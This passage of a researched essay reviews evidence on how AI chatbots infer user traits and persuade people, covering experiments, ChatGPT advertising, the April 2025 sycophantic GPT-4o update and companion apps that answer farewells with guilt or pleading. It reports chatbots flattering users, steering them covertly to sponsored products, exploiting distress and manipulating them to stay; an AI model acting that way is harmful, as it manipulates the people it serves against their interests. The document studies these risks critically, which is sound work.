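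The model's errors followed stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as living elsewhere, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A company that relied on these guesses would often tailor its messages to the wrong demographic group.

A company running a chatbot has less need to guess users' traits, because it also holds the messages that the researchers removed. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information. Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT histories with the Google and YouTube records of 212 Indian participants. Search histories were better for inferring religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for inferring age, education and voting preference.

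### Predicting which argument will change someone's mind

Knowing someone's age or agreeableness doesn't tell a company how persuadable they are. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tried to predict persuasion more directly, using the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The system works in four steps:

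1. A language model reads the post and writes a query about something the post doesn't reveal, such as whether the person values individual autonomy over collective benefit in healthcare.
2. The software uses this query to search the person's earlier posts and comments, of which there were 784 on average.
3. A second model turns the results into a short profile.
4. A third model reads the post, the profile and a comment, and predicts whether the comment will earn a delta.

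Because nobody had labelled which profiles were good, the researchers generated several for each post, checked which ones led to correct predictions, and trained the second model to write more like those. They trained the model that writes the queries by scoring people's old posts in a similar way.

They report F1 and AUC. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a comment that earned a delta above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

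| Model making the prediction | F1, no history | F1, with profile | AUC, no history | AUC, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The main result is that F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.47, but AUC rose much less. F1 depends partly on how readily a model answers "yes", so a change in that tendency may account for part of the gain. Even with the profile, the best system would put about one in three pairs of comments in the wrong order.

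Llama-3.3-70B did worse when given a list of demographic traits drawn from the same old posts, with an F1 of 0.38. Park and colleagues also found that no kind of information helped with every post. With the smallest model, describing how a person reasons tended to improve predictions for posts that judged political questions but worsen them for posts that judged social or moral ones. They conclude that a useful profile must vary with context rather than be a fixed list of traits.

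Another of their results makes it less clear that the profiles captured what persuades each person. If an old post revealed something important about its writer, it should help any competent model. But the usefulness of old posts was almost uncorrelated across the three models, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. The choice of posts also mattered less than the system's design suggests, since Llama-3.3-70B still reached an F1 of 0.43 when the trained profiler used randomly chosen posts.

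The forum also attracts people who have invited others to change their minds, and commenters chose their own arguments rather than being randomly assigned them. Park and colleagues predicted the results of past arguments and did not use the system to persuade anyone. Testing whether knowledge about a person makes a chatbot more persuasive requires an experiment in which some chatbots have that knowledge and others don't.

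### Giving a chatbot personal information

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people debate online about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

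Compared with an ordinary human opponent, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81%. Without the information, it raised them by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better when they had the information. The personalisation effect is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, which for odds is a ratio:

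$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.487$$

Personal information thus raised the odds by about 49%. The paper originally reported this gain as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected P to 0.07 in *Author Correction* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personal information could therefore have had no effect, or it could have more than doubled the odds. The error does not affect the evidence that personalised GPT-4 outperformed human debaters.

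A far larger study gives a much more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

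- They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a separate model to use the same information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

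The two studies' results are compatible. The debate experiment had about 150 people in each GPT-4 condition, too few to detect a gain as small as 5%, and its confidence interval includes effects of that size.

### Why the gain can be small

An invented example shows how personalisation can add little even when people differ a lot. Suppose a chatbot has two arguments. The first moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, and the second does the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument moves opinions by 8 points on average, while matching everyone perfectly would move them by 10. If the chatbot picks the right argument for only 60% of people, the average is

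$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$$

The personalisation effect is then just 0.4 points. If the chatbot were right less than half the time, personalising would be worse than using one argument for everybody. Similarly, in both experiments on donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one.

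Personalisation can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak generic message, just as individual prices in the puzzle game looked better than they were when compared with the company's actual pricing. The debate experiment may have had this problem, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal information its debates tended to leave people more attached to the side they had been assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised chatbots with ones that were already highly persuasive, which is closer to the comparison that defines the personalisation effect.

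Their comparison has a different limitation, because a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the person says. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a chatbot gains from receiving information in advance, beyond anything it learns during the conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering the person's own objections, although conversations also have room for more facts.

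Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This comes close to modeling persuadability during a conversation, and it works without a demographic profile. The method increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open models with only basic training for conversation, but by just 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. The prediction model may not have learned much about individuals, since the open models also made more factual claims with this method, and information-heavy arguments worked well in general. The share of the open models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

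None of these experiments gave a chatbot months of a person's conversations, which a popular assistant may hold. Park and colleagues' results suggest that such a history could be more useful than demographic labels, though only modestly so with their system. The models in the 2025 study are also old now, and newer ones may use personal information better. Few researchers have tested this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised the messages.

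### Changing opinions and changing actions

Most of this research measures opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

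The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, but other results support the same conclusion. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

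Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A system that learned from changes in opinion might therefore pick the wrong people to ask for a signature or a purchase. Persuadability depends on what a company wants people to do, as it did with the discounts and easier boards in mobile games.

The most successful strategy let the chatbot choose among all the other techniques during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single technique. The extra 2.5 points may come from fitting the technique to the person, or just from using several techniques on everyone.

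Long-term effects are less well studied. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) followed people for about two months, over more than one session. The 576 participants chose between more and less sustainable products before and after some of them talked to an animated character, such as a beluga whale, or typed to an ordinary chatbot. The rest had no conversation.

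The characters increased the number of sustainable choices, but the text chatbot had no effect. Two months later, after another session, only the whale group still made significantly more sustainable choices than the group with no conversation. Half the participants had dropped out by then, and the choices were hypothetical. The study also didn't vary how much the characters knew about people, so it can't show whether personalisation becomes more effective over repeated conversations.

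### Measuring the persuadability of one person

A randomised trial can show that a message works on average without revealing whom it persuaded. Suppose 40% of people buy a product if a chatbot doesn't recommend it, and 50% buy it if the chatbot does. Two very different populations would give these results:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy with or without the recommendation | 40% | 0% |
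| Buy only with it | 10% | 50% |
| Buy only without it | 0% | 40% |
| Don't buy either way | 50% | 10% |

The recommendation persuades 10% of the first population and dissuades nobody, while in the second it persuades 50% and dissuades 40%. The net gain is 10 percentage points in both, and even a larger trial could not tell the two populations apart, because nobody can both receive and not receive the same recommendation. The same uncertainty remains within any group of people who look alike in the data.

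If the company can repeat the experiment on one person, it can compare that person's response on days with and without a recommendation. If the person buys with probability $p_1$ on days with one and $p_0$ on days without, the number of days of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Measuring how an offer affects a single player can take a long time, as the two imaginary players from the first section show. Player B has a 2% chance of buying on a day without an offer and a 12% chance on a day with one. Detecting that difference would take about 98 days of each kind, or more than six months in total. Player A's chances are 40% and 41%, and detecting that difference would take about 37,800 days of each kind, or about two centuries in total.

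A system can make better use of a short record by combining it with the average for similar people. Suppose the true effects among people like B have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After 10 days of each kind, the best estimate would give B's own record about 17% of the weight and the group average the rest. After 100 days of each kind, B's record would get about two-thirds of the weight. An early estimate of one user's persuadability therefore depends mostly on data from similar people.

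Measuring a person's response through repeated trials assumes that earlier trials don't affect later ones. That is roughly true of routine reminders and small discounts, so repeated trials could estimate a person's average response to them. It is not true of arguments, because a person can't unhear a good one. Repeated trials also can't measure the effect of advice on a decision a person makes only once, such as whether to leave a marriage.

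Repeating a measurement can change the result. In the experiment with the whale, people who had no conversation still made 0.57 more sustainable choices on average when they repeated the task. Conversations with the characters added another 0.40 to 0.61. Someone tracking a single person without a control group could have mistaken the effect of practice for persuasion.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing individuals repeatedly. Each of 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the four, the chatbot secretly or openly received data on their heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensor data and 26% of those without.

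The study can estimate the data's average effect because the order of the conversations with and without data varied between people. It can't measure the effect on any one person, because each conversation was about a different topic and the person may have cared less about one topic than another.

Even the average effect may not be due to the sensors. When the researchers withheld the data, they also removed the instruction to adapt, and the chatbot then asked more questions and made fewer statements. A better comparison would keep the instruction but give the chatbot someone else's heart rate. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, the personal data would have contributed nothing.

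### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Before Wei, Qu and colleagues told participants about the sensors, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensor data than without it. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points. But the researchers found no clear evidence that the warning reduced the data's effect on opinions. The warning always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the lower ratings.

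*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested warnings in a much larger experiment, in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive as a reward. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five recent models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The detection score below is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

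| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

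The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but most people still chose a sponsored book. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intention, though it still outperformed the search page by 18 points. A company that wants to avoid detection may have to give up some sales.

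The sponsored books were chosen at random rather than matched to anyone's tastes or weaknesses, so the experiment shows how far a chatbot can steer people towards a product without a prior profile of them. Personalisation would have to improve on 61%, which is a high baseline.

Salvi and colleagues let people take $1 instead of the book, which brings the choice closer to a purchase. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it. Most people did not change their choice once they knew about the persuasion, which counts against calling it manipulation in their case, though with only $1 at stake they had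 little reason to reconsider.

A warning at the moment of manipulation may work better than a general one beforehand. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite another 2026 study by their team, *AI Watchdog*, in which people rarely detected a chatbot's manipulative messages but complied less when warned at the time. Software must recognise manipulation to issue such a warning, which is harder when a message is manipulative only because of the information the chatbot has about the reader.

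## The data, incentives and incidents of deployed chatbots

Game companies could profile players because they kept long records of each one, ran experiments on them, sold them things during play, and earned much of their money from a few of them. Some of this is now true of ChatGPT, which more than 1.2 billion people use each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, resemble free-to-play games even more closely.

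### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT can save facts about a user and refer back to earlier conversations, which is often useful because people don't have to explain their job or allergies every time. If a user has memory and personalised ads switched on, memories and past chats can also help choose the ads they see, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can switch off personalisation, delete the data used for ads, or open a temporary chat, which has no ads and doesn't use or update memory.

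OpenAI's rules for personalising ads seem to vary by region. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI asks people before it personalises their ads and otherwise relies on the current topic, rough location and device type. These may be the European rules, because the article appeared shortly after OpenAI announced ads in 31 European countries, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

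A game's telemetry might show that a player lost five times and then bought a booster, but a chatbot user may also explain the reason for their behaviour, such as a debt that keeps them awake. In an essay reprinted by DT Next, a researcher who quit OpenAI points out that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. The researcher argues that ads built on an archive of these disclosures could manipulate people "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

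### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on its users' approval. This contributed to a public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot much more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

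OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also found that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

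Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

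This incident is the closest real case to the simulations in which chatbots trained on approval learned to give harmful advice. It confirms that user feedback can push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear, and that satisfied users can make a harmful change look like an improvement. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also did not report that the model had learned to identify gullible users.

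The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring. It took two days because the change was obvious across a huge number of conversations. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, most people would have seen nothing unusual.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Those tests would have to include users' memories to catch the kind of targeting that standard tests missed in Williams and colleagues' chatbot. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people regret bad advice a week later, but it would help less with someone who grows dependent on the chatbot and remains satisfied.

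### Live experiments

The A/B test of GPT-4o was routine for OpenAI, which gives small groups of users a candidate model before launch and compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

These experiments compare whole models, and OpenAI describes looking at aggregate results. A company could use the same data to find out which kinds of people respond most to a warmer or more agreeable chatbot, as Ascarza and colleagues did with players who got easier boards. It would only have to match each user's randomly assigned model with what it already knows about that user. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this.

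### Advertising beside the answers

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and they were available in 89 countries. Only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads.

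The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies, with a label. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the software chooses them:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates further candidates.
3. Filters check each ad's relevance, its likely engagement and whether it breaks any rules.
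4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

A separate system writes ChatGPT's answers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence those answers, and that it will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data.

The separation should stop an advertiser from paying for a favourable answer. But OpenAI could still prefer, among several versions of ChatGPT, the one whose users happen to click on more ads, without anyone mentioning advertising to the model. The puzzle-game company that made its boards easier also raised spending indirectly, without planning to. OpenAI says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, and it could make this easier to check by publishing which measurements it considers when deciding whether to launch a model.

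### Keeping ads away from vulnerable people

OpenAI says ads can't appear near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, and it bans political advertising. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. In October 2026, it added that its safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

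These limits go further than anything in the game patents, but they mostly concern where an ad appears and what the advertiser receives. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a bereavement in March and asks for a soup recipe in April. The help page rules out an ad beside the first conversation and says advertisers never receive sensitive information. It also says past chats and memory can inform personalised ads, but not whether OpenAI disregards the bereavement when it chooses the ad beside the recipe.

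Software that protects vulnerable people also has to recognise them. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they state, how old the account is, when and how they use it and the general topics they discuss. This is behavioural profiling in a deployed chatbot, though here it is used to withhold ads. As with the monitoring British gambling companies do, it matters which other parts of the company can use the results.

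### Does any chatbot score users by persuadability?

No deployed chatbot is publicly known to score its users by how persuadable they are. The closest thing in OpenAI's documentation is a prediction of who will buy or sign up. An advertiser can choose to aim for a "conversion", such as a purchase or a sign-up, and set a maximum bid for one. The system then uses "predicted conversion likelihood" to set the advertiser's bid in the auction, according to OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*.

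That is purchase propensity, not persuadability. Take the two players from the first section, where an offer raises A's chance of buying from 40% to 41% and B's from 2% to 12%. Suppose an advertiser would pay $100 for a purchase and the system multiplies this by the predicted likelihood. (Real likelihoods would be far lower.)

| | Bid based on propensity | Value of the purchases the ad causes |
|---|---|---|
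| Person A | $41 | $1 |
| Person B | $12 | $10 |

The system would compete hardest to reach A, even though the ad is nearly wasted on A. Advertisers who choose to pay per view can also count purchases by people who saw the ad without clicking and bought later, though some of these people would have bought anyway.

As with lists of heavy spenders in games, a system that predicts purchases well will also tend to pick out compulsive shoppers. Advertisers can include or exclude "custom audiences", according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. In advertising, these are usually lists of people the advertiser already has data on, such as past customers, so an advertiser could do its own profiling before it uses ChatGPT.

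OpenAI has started to measure how much its ads increase sales. It is working with three measurement companies on experiments that compare the change in sales in areas with ads to the change in similar areas without them, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. One of the companies, WorkMagic, reported a statistically significant effect for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers.

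Such an experiment estimates how persuadable a region's population is on average. To estimate this for particular kinds of people, OpenAI would have to withhold an ad from some users at random and train a model on the difference, as Tencent did with its bonuses. OpenAI has far more users than it would need, and advertisers already send it data on purchases. Advertisers also have good reason to want this, because they would stop paying for customers like A.

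### Agents that sell

OpenAI's promise about independent answers covers what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that the company had begun testing Sponsored Agents in September 2026. Clicking on an ad opens a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The trade press had already spotted an early version, which MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described as answering questions, recommending products and collecting potential customers' details.

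A sponsored agent can sell during a conversation by asking what is holding somebody back and answering that objection, which a labelled ad of a few lines can't do. In the sponsored-book experiment, a chatbot that tried to persuade people did far better than a search page. Most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested exploited a customer's distress or money worries to push the option a company favoured.

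Users have some protection because they have clicked on an ad and should know that a business is behind the agent. OpenAI also says that the business sees only the messages users send it, so it doesn't receive their ChatGPT history. The agent would have to learn a person's weaknesses from the conversation, but a customer may well disclose them while explaining what they can afford.

### Subscriptions, limits and heavy users

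A flat subscription fixes what each user pays, so it removes the incentive game companies have to pursue heavy spenders, whose loot box spending has no similar limit. A Go subscriber pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, whether they send ten messages a day or a thousand. The heaviest users cost more to serve but bring in no more subscription revenue.

Subscriptions give a company a reason to prevent churn, meaning customers cancelling. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and its advertising principles also say that it doesn't optimise for time spent. But OpenAI does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

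That is often true, but whether players come back is also the measure that EOMM and Tencent's bonus system tried to improve. A promise not to maximise time spent therefore doesn't rule out maximising return visits, the most common goal in games. A person might return every day because the chatbot helps them at work or because they feel unable to decide anything without it, and the number of visits would be the same in both cases.

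Advertising weakens the protection that a flat price offers. Each reply is another chance to show an ad, and advertisers can pay per view, so a heavy user of the Free or Go plan can bring in more money than a light one. Such a user's spending with advertisers is also uncapped.

OpenAI's ad revenue per user is still small. A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than $1 each, although some of them never see ads. Playtika takes in about that much from each daily player every day. At least for now, OpenAI therefore has much less to gain than a social casino does from trying to make more money from any one user.

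Part of the free plan nevertheless works like a free-to-play game. Free users can avoid ads by accepting a lower message limit and losing some tools, such as image generation. When they reach the limit, ChatGPT may show them a banner that offers a paid plan or a return to ads. The limit resembles the gates in the puzzle games, except that opening a gate cost the game company nothing, while OpenAI has to pay for the computing power to answer messages. The limit also most affects people who use ChatGPT a lot and can't afford a subscription.

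### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps have stronger reasons to keep people engaged, because many earn money from ads and in-app purchases as well as subscriptions. People also often say goodbye to a chatbot, which signals that they are about to leave, whereas a game usually has to infer from falling activity that a player is about to quit.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share passed 50% in very long conversations. The researchers infer that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but longer conversations also give the software more chances to find a word such as "bye".

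They then tested how six popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent one of several farewells. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
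|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the paper's results. The abstract also describes the farewells as "real", although no human user sent them. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

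To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six randomly chosen replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Negative reactions among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | |
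| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 32.6% |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 10.9% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6.4% |
| Exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 20.8% |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The headline result is a 14-fold increase in engagement, though the average message counts give nearly 16-fold. These multiples are large because hardly anyone answered the friendly goodbye. The most effective reply gained 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

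De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. About three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. The replies fit the definition of manipulation fairly well, because they worked against what people had just said they wanted. However, participants were following the software's instruction to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave.

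Everyone in a given group of the experiment got the same words, and the apps in the audit used their tactics on new accounts or in fresh conversations, when they had almost no data on the user. A chatbot, like a confusing purchase button, can therefore manipulate people without modelling them.

We also can't tell why the apps behaved as they did. Flourish's clean record suggests that a company's goals matter, but it is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, whose creators may have written them to be clingy. Language models might also have picked up such farewells from fiction. Training on engagement is another possible cause, but the audit didn't look inside the apps to check.

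In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and coercive or needy language drew the worst reactions. The promise of "one more thing" held people longest and provoked the fewest complaints. Training on engagement therefore wouldn't necessarily produce the most alarming replies. A company that compared the five replies in an A/B test would probably keep the "one more thing" promise, which would be the hardest for users to recognise as manipulation.

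### Games and chatbots compared

| | Games | Chatbots | Scope for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company observes | Actions, timings and purchases | What people write about their lives, with past chats if memory is on | More in chatbots |
| What it can change | Difficulty, opponents, prices and offers | The wording of every reply, plus ads and sales agents | More in chatbots |
| How fast feedback arrives | Wins and purchases at once, churn after days | The next message within seconds, purchases when advertisers report them | More in chatbots for conversation, less for sales |
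| What it optimises | Retention and spending | Helpfulness, approval and return visits; for ads, clicks and purchases | Less in subscription chatbots, similar in some companion apps |
| How much one person can pay | Often no practical limit | A flat price for subscriptions, no limit on purchases through ads | Less in subscription chatbots |
| Who can inspect it | Mainly the company | The company, though users can read each reply and outsiders can send test messages | Less in chatbots |

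Chatbot companies get feedback on sales more slowly than game companies, which see every purchase as it happens. People usually buy on the advertiser's own website, so OpenAI has to wait for the advertiser to report the sale. Advertisers' figures for views and clicks, however, refresh about every 15 minutes, according to OpenAI's guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

The most useful difference between chatbots and games may be that chatbots are easier to inspect. A player can't see that the game has made the board easier or chosen an opponent for a reason, while a chatbot's user has the full text of every attempt to influence them. ChatGPT's users can also look up why they are seeing an ad and which topics OpenAI has linked to them. Outsiders have also begun to study these systems. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees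 the ads, and De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps without any company's internal data.

Auditors could extend that method to persuadability with pairs of invented users like the two versions of Mateo. But a chatbot would have learned most about a person from a long history, and an account with two years of conversations is much harder to fake.

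## Rules on profiling people's vulnerabilities

Laws can restrict a company when it infers that someone is easy to influence, when it uses that inference, or when it sells a feature, such as a loot box, that may harm some customers more than others. Data-protection law is the main limit on the inference. Most newer rules cover the use or the features, and some apply only if the company knows that the customer is vulnerable. This knowledge requirement is a weakness when software can find susceptible people without labelling them.

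### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) responds to a political mandate to tackle, among other things, "online profiling, especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The European Parliament and national governments can still change the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

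Authorities normally judge a commercial practice by its effect on an average consumer, but if it targets particularly vulnerable people, they can judge it by its effect on that group. The 2005 law ties vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5 of the proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

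In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) gives financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness as examples.

The proposed wording is stricter than those examples suggest. It may well cover someone whose partner has just died, but it may not cover someone who buys a little more when they feel lonely on Sunday evenings, because nothing has seriously impaired their judgment. A company can still profit from small changes in behaviour across millions of such lonely people.

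Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface. A chatbot would plausibly count as an online interface because it is software that people use directly. Regulators would have to decide whether the ban covers the wording of a chatbot's replies as well as its buttons and menus.

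The proposal also lists ten practices that would always be illegal. They include false claims of low stock, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a companion app that made people feel guilty about leaving could break the law without selling them anything.

Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against designs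 that companies test and profit from. An off switch also does little for someone who hasn't noticed that a chatbot is influencing them.

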